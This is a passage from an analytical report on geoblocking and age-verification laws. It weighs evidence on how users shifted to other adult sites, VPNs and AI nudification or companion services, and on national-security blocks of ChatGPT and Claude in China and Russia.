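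Location errors probably inflate the figure as well. Some of Comscore's home areas cross state lines. When Brown and colleagues kept only areas with more than 80% of their people in one state, the fall in Pornhub time grew from 54% to 60%, though this difference could be due to chance. Pornhub also makes mistakes when it looks up visitors' locations. More than half of the adult-site time in the panel was on mobile devices, and IP databases often misplace mobile connections by 200 km. Some people near a state border may therefore have reached Pornhub without trying to get around the block.

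These figures are still the closest available proxy for k in the comply-or-leave formula, the share of profit that a provider keeps when users circumvent its block. Pornhub kept up to 46% of its viewing time in the states it left. The share of profit it kept may be higher or lower, depending on what advertisers pay for a viewer who appears to be somewhere else.

### Why searches tell a different story

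Lang, Listyg and colleagues studied the same laws in *Do Age-Verification Bills Change Search Behavior?* (2025), and later published the results in a journal as *Age Verification and Public Adaptation* (2026). They used Google Trends, which reports how popular a search term is in each state. To estimate what would have happened without the laws, they used a version of the synthetic control method, which combines states without a law into a comparison fitted to match the affected states' searches before the law took effect. They chose their main specification in advance, and the direction of the results held across 3,200 alternative estimates.

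| | Change in searches over three months | Change in time spent, second month |
|---|---|---|
| Pornhub | −51% | −54% |
| XVideos | +48.1% | +33% |
| VPNs | +23.6% | Not recorded |
| Pornography in general | +4.3% (the word "porn") | −8% (all adult sites) |

The search column comes from Lang and colleagues, and the time column from Brown and colleagues. The two columns agree closely on Pornhub. In the other rows, the search data could easily mislead readers about how much people were watching.

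Google Trends scores each term against that term's own peak, so a 51% fall for one site and a 48.1% rise for another don't cancel out or show that nearly everyone switched. Use of Pornhub fell by 0.76 minutes per device per week, while use of XVideos rose by 0.32 minutes.

More searches also don't necessarily mean more visits. Searches for "porn" rose while time on adult sites fell, probably because people who had lost their usual site were looking for another. More than half of the extra VPN searches came in the first month, but, as in Italy, a brief spike doesn't show how many people kept using a VPN.

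Google also locates searchers by IP address. When a Texan uses a VPN, Google counts their searches in the place where the VPN server is. This exaggerates the fall in searches for Pornhub in Texas and could raise the recorded number in the comparison states.

Search data are free and almost immediate, and they track actual traffic fairly well. Lang and colleagues found correlations above 0.8 for both sites. The data quickly show whether people have noticed a block and what they are looking for instead, but not how many hours of use moved, continued or stopped, which one needs to know to judge whether the block reduced harm.

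### When a block increases total harm

For every 100 hours that users spent on adult sites before the blocks, 50 were on non-compliant sites. After the blocks, the total fell to 90 hours, but 60 of those were on non-compliant sites, so their share rose from half to two-thirds. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much worse an hour on a non-compliant site is than an hour on a compliant one.

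As an illustration, suppose an hour at a compliant site causes harm c and an hour at a non-compliant site causes harm n. Total harm was 50c + 50n before the blocks and 30c + 60n after them. The change is

**10n − 20c**

so total harm rises if n is more than twice c. The table sets c at 1 and uses invented values for n.

| n | Harm before | Harm after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 90 | −10 |
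| 1.5 | 125 | 120 | −5 |
| 2 | 150 | 150 | 0 |
| 3 | 200 | 210 | +10 |

The threshold is 2 because, of the 20 hours that left the compliant sites, half moved elsewhere and half stopped. If 16 had moved, total harm would have risen whenever n was more than 1.25 times c. The number of VPN hours doesn't affect the threshold, since those hours add the same harm before and after the block.

Nobody has measured n or c. A site that ignores an age law may well be careless about other things. Legal academics told Ofcom that people who move to non-compliant sites can end up on sites with pirated or illegal content. Pornhub, by contrast, removed all its unverified videos after the scandal. But XVideos and XNXX are big, established businesses, and most of their content may be no worse than Pornhub's.

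The calculation assumes that an hour watched through a VPN is as harmful as an hour watched before the block. This may overstate the harm if some of those viewers were adults who had passed an age check, and understate it if people installed free VPNs that put their data at risk. The calculation also gives every user's hour the same weight, although the laws exist to protect children.

The calculation also compares the blocks with having no law. A legislature would probably rather know how they compare with the outcome it wanted, in which Pornhub stayed and checked ages.

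### Age checks drive people away too

*Measuring User Responses to Online Age Verification Mechanisms Through A Deceptive Experiment* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how different age checks affected 1,635 adults' decisions to view R-rated material. When they only had to tick a box, 99% went ahead, compared with between 23% and 27% when they had to show a government ID.

If visitors to Pornhub behave in the same way, an ID check would leave the site with about a quarter of its audience, whereas a block left it with up to 46% of its viewing time. This comparison is rough, because it sets a share of people against a share of viewing time and because R-rated material isn't pornography. But it suggests that a site can lose less traffic by blocking a state than by checking IDs, which it would also have to pay for.

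Lang and colleagues found much the same shift in searches in Louisiana, where Pornhub stayed and complied, as in the states that it left. Compliance therefore also seems to displace users, at least while popular rivals don't check ages.

Lighter age checks seem to drive away fewer users. In the UK, where sites can estimate age from a selfie, about a third of users gave up rather than prove their age, according to Biometric Update's *Is age verification killing porn site traffic?*. Pornhub introduced checks there in July 2025 but stopped accepting new British users in February 2026, so even a lighter rule didn't keep it fully in the market. Pornhub's owner, Aylo, has been campaigning for age checks to be done by phones and computers rather than by websites, which gives it a bargaining reason to withdraw as well as a commercial one.

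### VPNs and children in the UK

Adult sites do little to stop VPN users. In *X-rated Compliance Theater*, Lavermicocca, Carminati and Longari (2026) audited 154 adult sites popular in Italy, Germany, France and the UK. They visited each site through two commercial VPN services, and only one site detected and refused them. Two more checked every visitor's age regardless of country. Many of the others had no age checks to evade, but 69 of the 154 did check visitors from the UK. A site that turned VPN users away would lose traffic and gain little, especially in the UK, where Ofcom doesn't hold a site responsible for people who find a VPN on their own.

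The Online Safety Act's duties to protect children took full effect in July 2025. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* (2026) found that by June 2026, 64 of the 100 most popular pornography services were checking ages, ten were blocking UK users, and 26 were doing neither. The British figures therefore mostly show what happens when sites comply.

The number of people using VPN apps each day temporarily doubled to about 1.5 million, according to the UK government's *Children's circumvention behaviours online*. Children don't seem to account for much of the increase. PocketGamer.biz's *Ofcom warns children remain exposed to online safety risks across platforms* reports that a quarter of those aged 11 to 17 had used a VPN in the previous six months, but only 5% told Ofcom they had used one to reach content or features meant for older people. Ofcom warns that children may not admit to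 this in a survey.

Ofcom also tracked the devices of a panel of 8- to 14-year-olds between October 2025 and March 2026, so these results didn't depend on what children said. It found that 8% of the children visited a pornography service within a month. Half of these visited only sites with age checks. Nearly nine in ten visits lasted less than 30 seconds, which suggests that many of the children left when they met an age check.

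The other half, about 4% of the panel, found sites that were open to anyone. Five children visited pornography services both before and after the checks began. Their visits to Pornhub fell from 122 to eight, but four of the five visited more sites than before. One 14-year-old boy used only Pornhub before the checks and tried 25 services after they began. Five children are too few to estimate how common this is, but they show that some children respond to a check by searching for a site without one.

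Traffic estimates for all users are consistent with this. Visits to sites that introduced age checks fell sharply, while ten of the 17 sites without checks that Ofcom tracked gained visitors. Ofcom concludes that checks work on individual services but not yet across the sector.

### Whether deterring a tenth is enough

Supporters of these laws can reply that no rule stops everyone, and that cutting use by even a tenth is worthwhile. They can add that the people who stop are probably those who most need protecting, since a ten-year-old who follows a link by accident won't install a VPN to get around the block, while a determined adult will. Lavermicocca and colleagues acknowledge that regulators may be aiming at "incidental or low-effort access". *Did Conservatives Get Pornography Regulation Wrong?*, an article from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative think tank, makes a similar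 case for a separate zone for adult sites, which would help parents keep children from stumbling across pornography.

The average in the harm calculation understates the benefit if most of the harm falls on children and most of the hours that stopped were theirs. The American evidence on this is mixed. Adults aged 18 to 24 cut back less than those aged 25 to 44, apparently because more of them used VPNs. If teenagers behave like young adults, the laws reduce their viewing less than their parents'. But time on adult sites fell more on home computers in households with children than on those in other households, as would be expected if some children had stopped. In every group that Brown and colleagues examined, time on adult sites fell by 15% or less.

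The argument about accidental exposure is also stronger in the UK than in the United States. All ten of the UK's most popular pornography services check ages, so a child who comes across one of them will usually face an age check. In the American states, viewers already spent half of their time on sites with no barrier, and a child could stumble on XVideos as easily as on Pornhub.

The economist George Ford, writing for the Phoenix Center (2025), a Washington think tank, set a much higher bar. He argued that the laws can be justified only if they deter minors at more than 25 times the rate of adults. This assumes that an adult's right to lawful material counts as much as preventing harm to a child. Anyone who gives children's safety more weight will accept a lower ratio. The US Supreme Court upheld Texas's law in June 2025. Under the European Commission's guidelines on protecting minors,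 an age check is ineffective if children of the relevant age can easily bypass it, according to *Assessing Age Assurance Technologies* (Lueks, Dreyer and colleagues, 2026).

### Whether the checks spread to other places

Some sites check ages where no law requires it. Researchers at Georgia Tech found age-check providers on more than 1,500 websites when they browsed from Georgia and Texas, and on more than 500 when they browsed from New York, which has no such law. Most of the 500 appeared to fall under the laws of other states. A company that has already paid for a checking system may find it simpler to leave it on everywhere, as Bradford's theory of the Brussels effect predicts.

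There is much less sign of this in Europe. Of the 154 sites that Lavermicocca and colleagues audited, 69 checked the ages of visitors in the UK, 38 did so in France and only four in Italy, although Italy also requires age checks. These checks drive visitors away, so most sites seem to use them only where they expect a regulator to act.

### What carries over to AI

The method applies to AI better than the numbers do. To find out whether blocking a chatbot had increased harm, a regulator could estimate what share of the lost use moved elsewhere and how much worse the substitutes were. It would need records like Comscore's, which tie a device to a home address, because search and website traffic data don't show where VPN users live.

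The 30 hours attributed to VPNs probably overstate how much VPN use an AI company should expect. Most of the big adult sites are free and need no account, so an IP address check is often the only barrier, whereas chatbot providers can also check phone numbers and payment cards.

People who left Pornhub mostly went to its biggest rivals. If users of a blocked chatbot do the same, the effect on safety depends on which large competitors remain. Someone who moves from ChatGPT to Claude probably isn't much worse off. The risk is greater if all the careful providers leave and the best-known remaining service is careless, which is roughly what happened in the US states that sites blocked.

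Hours of use are a poor measure of harm for some AI risks. Pornography laws address the effects of viewing on many ordinary users, so adding up their time makes sense. But when a model could help someone plan a cyberattack, nearly all of the danger comes from a handful of people, who are the least likely to give up when blocked. A block could cut total use by a tenth by stopping only harmless use, while the one would-be attacker switches to a downloadable model with no safeguards.

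## AI image and companion services that blocked users or features

The UK's requirement that services keep children away from pornography took full effect on 25 July 2025. It covers ordinary adult sites and some AI services that produce sexual content. Two popular AI services, Civitai and Janitor AI, blocked the UK the night before. Undress, a site that used AI to remove the clothes from photos of people, had already blocked the UK after Ofcom began investigating it. In January 2026, users of the social network X were making sexualised images of real people with the chatbot Grok. X kept serving the countries that objected and said it would instead block the function where such images were illegal.

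### Why Civitai and Janitor AI left

Civitai hosts AI image models that users have made or adapted and that visitors can download and run at home. In *Civitai Blocking Access to the United Kingdom*, the Slashdot user Shakes Fist quotes the company's announcement. Civitai said the Online Safety Act would require two legal risk assessments, continuing paperwork, age verification and more moderation, including the removal of material that British law treats as extreme pornography. It expected tens of thousands of dollars in legal fees, and said it would also need a full-time legal team and extra moderators, which it couldn't afford.

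Most of these costs are fixed. A risk assessment takes about as long for a site with 10,000 British users as for one with 10 million. In the comply-or-leave formula, a small service can therefore have nearly the same C as a large one but a much smaller R.

Civitai seems to have overestimated the legal danger. It feared that directors could become criminally liable if Ofcom found failures in child safety or moderation, but the Act makes only a few kinds of failure criminal. It also cited a £1.05 million fine on OnlyFans in March 2025 as proof that Ofcom was already applying the new penalties. BBC News' *Deepfake 'nudify' site fined £55,000 over lack of age checks* describes a November 2025 fine as the second under the Act, after 4chan's, so the OnlyFans fine must have come under another law. These mistakes tend to support Civitai's complaint that a small team couldn't work out what the law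 required.

Civitai had met the Home Office several times to defend its AI-generated content, and its block page asked British users to write to their members of Parliament. The forum thread *Civitai, a popular platform for hosting AI-generated images and a model repository* reproduces the page. A petition questioning the block gathered more than 17,000 signatures, enough to require a government response. But Civitai said it expected British rules to get stricter, so it doesn't seem to have left mainly to win concessions. There is no sign that it has returned.

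Janitor AI, where people create characters and chat with them, blocked the UK on the same day, according to airhangerf15's *JanitorAI Blocks UK Access Due to UK's Online Safety Act*. Janitor AI's *FAQ* (2025) gives the lack of age checks as the reason. JikGuard's *Some game firms are struggling with the complexities* quotes a longer blog post by Shep, who had expected some new moderation rules and admitted to having "completely botched understanding what this thing actually requires". The post also mentioned the cost of age verification and the size of the penalties.

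Age checks may cost a company more in lost visitors than in fees. Pornhub told BBC News that its British visitors had fallen by 77% since it introduced checks. Some of the missing visitors were probably still using the site through VPNs, but even half that loss would be serious for a small company.

Janitor AI seems to have returned to the UK by 2026 without explicit chat. A tester for VPNOverview could open the site and talk to its characters, but got a mild story after asking for an explicit one. Users state their own age, and the site offers no ID check. This evidence is weak because VPNOverview makes money by recommending VPNs, so it benefits if the British version sounds disappointing. If the report is accurate, Janitor AI replaced a full withdrawal with a feature block, and avoided age checks by removing the content that required them.

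That is a reasonable result for a law about pornography, but it doesn't address other worries about companion services, such as a lonely 14-year-old talking to a character every night. Civitai would find it harder to do the same because it would have to decide which of its models can make explicit images, and many models made for other purposes can.

### Undress and Joi

Ofcom began investigating Itai Tech Ltd, the operator of Undress, in May 2025, and the site blocked UK addresses shortly afterwards. In November Ofcom (2025) fined the company £50,000 for lacking effective age checks and £5,000 for not complying with an information request. Ofcom said it took the block into account when setting the larger fine, but didn't say how much higher the fine would otherwise have been. The law firm Linklaters writes in *The first proper year of the UK's Online Safety Act* that Itai Tech took itself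 out of the Act's scope by geoblocking. The company was still penalised for what it had done before the block.

Unlike the suicide forum's provider, Itai Tech was on the UK company register, which should have made the fine easier to collect. But BBC News found that the company had recently applied to be struck off. Creditors can object, but if the application succeeds, there may be no company left to pay the fine.

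Ofcom punished Undress for failing to keep children from seeing pornography. But the people most at risk from a nudification site are those in the photos, and an age check would have done little to protect them, because an adult who passed it could still have made a fake nude of a colleague. Blocking UK users was probably better for British women than complying by adding an age check, because it kept casual users in the UK off the site.

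In January 2026 Ofcom opened a case against Novi Ltd, which runs the AI companion site Joi.com. Ofcom's *Investigation into Novi Ltd’s compliance* (2026) cites concerns that Joi lacked effective age checks and that Novi may not have kept a written assessment of whether children were likely to use the site. The case was still open in June 2026.

Ofcom can pursue Joi because of the kind of content on its site. According to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*, the Online Safety Act covers a chatbot only if it lets users interact with one another, offers search or produces pornography, and many chatbots fall partly or wholly outside it. A private companion bot that stopped producing pornography might therefore no longer be covered, even without blocking anyone. Janitor AI probably couldn't avoid the Act this way, because its users share the characters they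 create.

### How X responded to the Grok scandal

In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could post a photo of a real person and ask Grok to undress them. The Decoder's *European Commission opens new investigation into X over Grok* cites an estimate of at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women in nine days. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, gives a figure of at least 23,000 child sexual abuse images. Vergnolle also cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of monthly users.

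X first restricted Grok's image tool to paying subscribers, then changed its approach under pressure from European regulators, according to BHRRC's *EU Commission launches inquiry under DSA into X over sexually explicit images*. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) lists Malaysia and Indonesia among the countries that took action, and both temporarily blocked Grok. In mid-January, X said it had introduced measures to stop users from turning pictures of real people into explicit images and would geoblock the function where such images were illegal.

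X was in much the same position as Meta in Canada, since it could drop image editing in some countries and keep its users and advertising there. Civitai and Undress would have had little left to offer after removing the functions that caused their legal trouble.

X's measures did not work reliably. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) reports that Reuters tested Grok after the changes and found that it still produced sexualised images of people, even when the tester said that the subjects had not consented. The article doesn't give results by country, so it is unclear whether the geoblock or Grok's general safeguards failed.

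A feature block is also harder to check than a block on a whole website. A regulator has to try many photos and wordings, because a model that refuses one request may accept a slightly different one, and the company can change the model at any time.

### What the regulators have decided since

Ofcom opened its investigation of X on 12 January 2026. Three days later it called X's measures a "welcome development" but kept the case open, according to CMS's *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?*. Digital Policy Alert, a database of regulatory decisions, records that Ofcom decided on 3 February that xAI, Grok's developer, was outside its jurisdiction in the case, and that two weeks later Ofcom announced an audit of X and of Grok on X. In the audit, its researchers would use accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled.

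On 14 October Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content and the related systems for reports and complaints. Ofcom's *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) explains that users who had not completed an age check could sometimes see pornography on X, and that X fixed this when Ofcom raised it. Ofcom said the problem was not directly connected to the Grok reports. By early December Ofcom had not published even provisional findings on the Grok images.

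Ofcom's investigation covers Grok as part of X, but not the separate Grok service that xAI offers. Users who met the block on X therefore had an obvious place to try next.

The European Commission opened its own case on 26 January under the Digital Services Act, which requires the largest platforms to assess and reduce the risks their services create. *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (European Commission, 2026) says the investigation will examine whether X did this properly before and while deploying Grok's functions in the EU. An official told reporters that X's measures had not convinced the Commission. X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok, and in one of them it classed the spread of child abuse imagery as a "low risk item", according to Vergnolle. The case was still undecided on 3 December.

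X changed Grok within days of the scandal, but neither regulator has reached a decision after more than ten months. As with ChatGPT in Italy, the pressure that led to changes came early. A later finding could still matter because both regulators are examining whether X broke its duties before it restricted the function, and the restriction would not undo any earlier breach.

### What a feature block leaves undone for victims

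A feature block checks the location of the person making the image, but the victim may be somewhere else. Suppose X refuses requests from the UK to edit a photo of a nurse in Cardiff to undress her. A stranger in a country without the block can still make the picture, which can then appear on X in Britain. X has a duty to deal with illegal images there, but the nurse may have to find and report the picture herself. The block also doesn't affect images made earlier.

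People in the UK can also switch to another tool. The best evidence that such tools are easy to find comes from the EU. The European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (2026) announced a ban on AI systems for making non-consensual intimate images from 2 December 2026. Kitson's *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect* (2026) reports that a provider can stay on the EU market only with adequate safeguards, such as safe prompt design or abuse detection. The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover.

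*The EU's ban on AI nudifiers starts today* (Mantzarlis and Shultz, 2026) reported that nine of the ten biggest nudification sites were still available in at least two EU countries as the ban took effect. The researchers gave each site a realistic AI-generated picture of a woman. Eight of the ten removed some of the clothing, and six undressed the woman completely without asking for payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *EU Nudifier App Ban Takes Effect* (2026). The only safeguard was a box where users confirmed that they had consent.

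A test on the ban's first day can't show how well the ban will eventually work. *EU bans AI 'nudification' but apps still online* (NewsIreland.EU, 2026) reports that one site, run under Estonian law, had apparently gone offline. It also reports that the Commission had asked Apple, Google and Meta how they were preventing the spread of these tools. Users who found Grok restricted that week still had at least eight working alternatives.

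The same article says that the sites drew over 38 million visits in October, including more than six million from the EU. If all ten had geoblocked the EU perfectly, over 80% of the visits would have continued. The risk to Europeans could have fallen by a larger share than the visits, because many people who make these images know the victim, and a block in the victim's own country reaches classmates, colleagues and former partners. It does much less for a politician or a singer, whom strangers anywhere might target.

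In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured that second risk for the European Parliament. They searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members and found 50 whom the sites depicted in or associated with deepfake pornography. Of these, 46 were women, about one in six of the women in the Parliament. Only eight members appeared in manipulated images that were still online. Another 22 appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a link to a nudification app beside the politician's biography or portrait. The one-in-six figure therefore includes many women for whom the researchers found a link to such an app but no finished image.

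Shultz and colleagues argue in a brief that the EU's strongest duties fall on the largest platforms, while most of the harm occurs on small sites, often offshore. They would place duties on app stores, payment firms, hosting companies and domain registrars instead, and have search engines remove a domain from their results once the authorities have seized it. These measures could affect a site that ignores the law but not someone who has already downloaded an image model, though Shultz and colleagues also ask the EU to address the misuse of such models.

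Training a model not to undress real people would protect victims better than a geoblock, because the refusal applies wherever the user and the victim are, at least until someone finds a way around it. The EU ban encourages this approach by accepting safeguards as an alternative to leaving the market, but a site that would rather not install them can geoblock the EU instead.

### MrDeepfakes and the sites that stayed open

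The closest study of displacement in this area concerns the closure of MrDeepfakes, one of the best-known sites for deepfake pornography. The site shut down permanently a week after the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April 2025. It said a critical service provider had cut it off. The Act makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-generated ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request.

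In *Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2025) counted weekly posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025: 4chan and two large forums that they call Website A and Website B. As in the study of searches for adult sites, they built a synthetic control for each deepfake category, here from other pornographic categories on the same site. The table gives the average gap between each category and its control after the House vote.

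To judge whether a gap could be due to chance, they repeated the calculation for each unaffected category as if the law had targeted it. The last column shows the deepfake category's rank among the categories, based on how much each differed from its control after the vote relative to before.

| Site and category | What they counted | Average weekly gap | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Website A, deepfakes | Posts | +737 | 1st of 27 |
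| Website A, deepfakes | Newly active contributors | +111 | 1st of 27 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Posts | +103 | 1st of 51 |
| Website B, "AI-generated" | Newly active contributors | +11 | 1st of 56 |
| Website B, "Fakes" | Posts | +17 | 23rd of 43 |
| Website B, "Celebrities" | Posts | −65 | 8th of 48 |
| 4chan, adult requests | Posts | +3,294 | 1st of 10 |

Activity stayed at or above the control everywhere except in Website B's "Celebrities" category, where the fall was small enough to be chance. The 4chan result is weaker than its size suggests, because the deepfake category had a 10% chance of coming first among the ten categories even if nothing had happened. 4chan was also offline from 14 to 25 April, which makes the weeks around the vote hard to compare.

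People use the 4chan board mostly to ask others to make images for them. In a random sample of 1,000 opening posts, 86% were requests for deepfake pornography. Most targets seemed to be private individuals, often girlfriends, wives, coworkers and classmates.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the two events moved deepfake activity to other sites and did not reduce it. The evidence that activity did not fall is stronger than the evidence that it moved. They did not follow individual users from MrDeepfakes, and the site was too small to be a likely source of most of the increase. According to the paper, it had 48,734 posts in about seven years, or roughly 130 a week. Website A alone gained more than five times as many posts per week. MrDeepfakes may have been busier than average at the end, but probably not by that much.

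Better and cheaper AI tools are another possible explanation. The synthetic control assumes that AI-generated pornography would have kept growing in step with other genres, but there were good reasons for it to grow faster in the summer of 2025. The comparison categories couldn't capture this because they mostly contained ordinary pornography.

The timing is also hard to interpret. The vote and the closure came a week apart, so the study can't separate their effects. On Website A the rise began in mid-March, before either event and close to a British deadline for risk assessments under the Online Safety Act. When Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro moved the starting date to that deadline, they found a similar increase, but that doesn't show which law, if any, caused it. The study also ended before May 2026, when the Take It Down Act's removal duties took effect for platforms, so it mostly tests whether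 the prospect of enforcement deterred people.

MrDeepfakes closed for everyone, so its users couldn't get back in with a VPN. All else equal, a closure should push more people to other sites than a geoblock does. The study therefore shows that substitutes were ready to absorb more users, but it doesn't measure how many people in the UK left Civitai for another site. Older cases are similar. MrDeepfakes opened a week after Reddit banned its main deepfake forum. In 2018, two large American sites for sex advertisements closed after Congress passed laws against trafficking. Research cited by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro found that advertisements and visits to offshore sites rose within months.

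### Where the users of the blocked services went

Very little is known about where British users went after Civitai, Janitor AI and Undress blocked them. Civitai's announcement and Janitor AI's FAQ don't include the number of British users each service had. VPN use in the UK rose sharply in the same week, but the blocks began within hours of age checks starting on the country's biggest pornography sites. National VPN figures therefore can't show how much of the rise came from people trying to reach an AI service.

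Users of the three services probably responded to the blocks in different ways. A Civitai user who had already downloaded a model could keep running it on their own computer, and would have needed a VPN or another model library only to get something new. Someone who had spent months on a character at Janitor AI had a stronger reason to get around the block, because the character and the old conversations were on that site. An Undress user had no such reason to return and could choose from many similar sites. These are guesses based on how the services work.

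Several kinds of data would help:

- **Old accounts.** Civitai and Janitor AI could count British accounts that suddenly seemed to be abroad, as OpenAI could have done in Italy, though this would miss people who opened new accounts.
- **Device records.** A panel like Comscore's would help here too, but it would need to be large, since far fewer people use character chat than pornography sites.
- **Model downloads.** Other libraries could report how many downloads came from the UK before and after July 2025.
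- **Safety tests of the substitutes.** Researchers could send the same requests to the blocked service and to its rivals, as Mantzarlis and Shultz did with nudification sites. Without this, the displacement arithmetic from the adult-site studies has no value for how much worse the substitutes are.
- **Reports from victims.** Police forces and helplines could record which tool made an image when they know it. For Undress and Grok this matters more than traffic, since one user can harm dozens of people.

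Civitai's block on British users is the hardest case to judge, even in principle. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro say the site has long been associated with making deepfake pornography but tightened its policies in 2025 as the American law approached. It turned to cryptocurrency payments after a mainstream payment processor dropped it. The block may have made things worse if British users moved to a library with no such policies, but it made almost no difference to safety if most of them only wanted to make harmless images and kept using the models they already had.

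## Blocks on national security grounds: China, Russia and the US order of June 2026

Unlike Civitai and Janitor AI, which blocked the UK because of British law, OpenAI and Anthropic block China and Russia mostly to carry out their own policies or those of the US government. These blocks are therefore weak evidence of how much a local regulator can demand from a company. But they are the longest-running geoblocks on leading AI models, and the best evidence of what people do when such a model stays unavailable for years. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to deny all foreigners access to two models, and Anthropic complied by switching them off for everyone.

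### From countries to owners

ChatGPT has never been officially available in China, Russia or Iran. Early users needed both an IP address and a phone number from a supported country (Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy, 2024, *Where there's a will there's a way*).

OpenAI was less strict with developers who used its API. In June 2024 it warned developers in China that it would start blocking them in July, which Bloomberg's *OpenAI Warns it Will Block Access to AI Tools From China* (2024) describes as enforcing an existing policy. *OpenAI Blocks China and Elsewhere* reports that the change also affected Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia, Syria and Venezuela, and that OpenAI seemed to have been answering API requests from these countries all along. Answering them would have counted against OpenAI in a case like those against the crypto exchanges.

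OpenAI didn't say why it excluded particular territories, as ABC News' *Hong Kong is testing out its own ChatGPT-style tool* points out. Bloomberg couldn't establish what prompted the cut-off either, but it mentioned growing pressure from Washington and OpenAI's recent announcement that it had shut down at least five covert influence operations.

Anthropic explained its policy in September 2025, complaining that Chinese companies were using Claude through subsidiaries in other countries. Its *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) therefore excludes any company, wherever it operates, if firms from unsupported regions directly or indirectly own more than 50% of it. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore lost access under this rule, although Claude is available in Singapore.

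Anthropic argued that Chinese law can force companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services. It also feared distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one. This concern is partly commercial, since distillation helps competitors as well as armies. But an executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost Anthropic revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars, according to Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025).

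A provider enforcing a rule about ownership has to ask for documents or look for patterns in how customers pay and log in, because an IP address can't show who owns a company.

### Identity checks and the reports from Russian users

Claude users in Russia began reporting on 1 October 2026 that their accounts had been closed. The Moscow Times' *Пользователи ИИ от Claude в России пожаловались на блокировку аккаунтов* (2026) describes letters from Anthropic citing suspicious signals that pointed to a violation of its rules. One user had been paying $200 a month for more than a year.

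Later that month, people on Reddit, X and Telegram said that Anthropic had closed their accounts after they verified their identity with Russian documents (Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026)). One was a paying subscriber in New Zealand. Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026) notes that Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason.

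These reports are weak evidence of a ban on Russian passports. Anthropic says on its support page that it may ban an account after verification if the user created it in an unsupported location, among other reasons. Someone who opened an account in Moscow and then moved to Auckland could lose it for that reason, whatever passport they hold. People who passed the check also have little reason to post about it. Chinese passport holders gave differing reports, and some said they could still use Claude, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*.

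Russian media added to the confusion in November by reporting that Anthropic was about to bar employees of Russian companies, even those working abroad. Meduza's *Russian media outlets are reporting a ‘new’ Claude AI ban* (2026) pointed out that the rule had existed since 2025.

The identity checks probably make the block harder to get around, but they also make mistakes more serious. A user whose account is wrongly closed can lose a year of work, compared with the evening of trouble that a wrong IP lookup usually causes.

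### China keeps foreign models out too

China's rules on generative AI took effect in August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion has to pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. If a foreign service doesn't comply, the internet regulator can have it blocked. Before the rules took effect, the authorities had reportedly told China's big technology companies not to offer ChatGPT.

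If OpenAI lifted its own block, ChatGPT would still need official approval to operate in China. OpenAI might well not want that approval, because the rules also restrict what a chatbot can say about politics. The effects of the American blocks are therefore hard to isolate. When a Chinese user switches to a Chinese chatbot, both governments and the American company may have contributed to the switch.

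### ChatGPT in scientific papers

Bao and colleagues looked for signs of ChatGPT use in preprints, papers that scientists post online before a journal accepts them. Early versions of ChatGPT overused words such as "delve" and "intricate". The researchers took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, had ChatGPT polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. They then ran the classifier on preprints posted up to March 2024.

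By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 22% of preprints from China, compared with 11% from countries where ChatGPT was legally available. The table shows the percentage-point difference between countries without and with legal access, adjusted for field and month. A positive number means that countries without legal access used ChatGPT more.

| Preprints | First ten weeks of ChatGPT | Whole period, to March 2024 |
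|---|---|---|
| Biology and medicine | 0.0 | +7.9 |
| Computing, physics and related fields | −2.1 (not significant) | +2.2 |
| Asian countries where English isn't an official language | −0.7 (not significant) | +2.2 |

The first ten weeks are interesting because ChatGPT had no major public rival yet, but they show very little because few scientists were using it and the classifier makes mistakes. Before ChatGPT existed, the classifier already flagged 4.5% of computing and physics preprints from countries that later had access, and 2.8% of those from other countries. That 1.7-point gap accounts for most of the −2.1-point difference.

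The figures for the whole period are more informative, but the block could still have had an effect, since scientists in China may have had more use for a tool that improves their English. Bao and colleagues tried to account for this by comparing only Asian countries without English as an official language. This helps, but Chinese scientists could still differ from Japanese or Korean ones, for example in how much pressure they face to publish.

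Polishing an abstract also takes only one request, so if the block cut a laboratory's use from 100 requests a month to five, its abstracts might look the same. The study can show how many scientists got some access, but not how much use they lost.

Bao and colleagues conclude that restricting ChatGPT by country has been ineffective in science. A safer conclusion is that the block didn't stop motivated professionals from using ChatGPT at least occasionally. The data end before OpenAI's July 2024 cut-off and Anthropic's identity checks, so they measure the effect of a fairly lax block.

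### Did the blocks speed up Chinese models?

Chinese companies saw OpenAI's cut-off as an opportunity. Bloomberg reported that Alibaba and Zhipu AI posted notices encouraging developers to switch to their products, and Baidu also tried to attract OpenAI's former users. Hong Kong, which OpenAI doesn't support either, was testing its own ChatGPT-style tool.

Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) goes further, saying the absence of OpenAI's products spurred the growth of Chinese models. This is plausible because a company with no foreign rivals at home gets more customers and more revenue for research. But nobody seems to have measured the effect, and several facts suggest that the American blocks were not the main cause.

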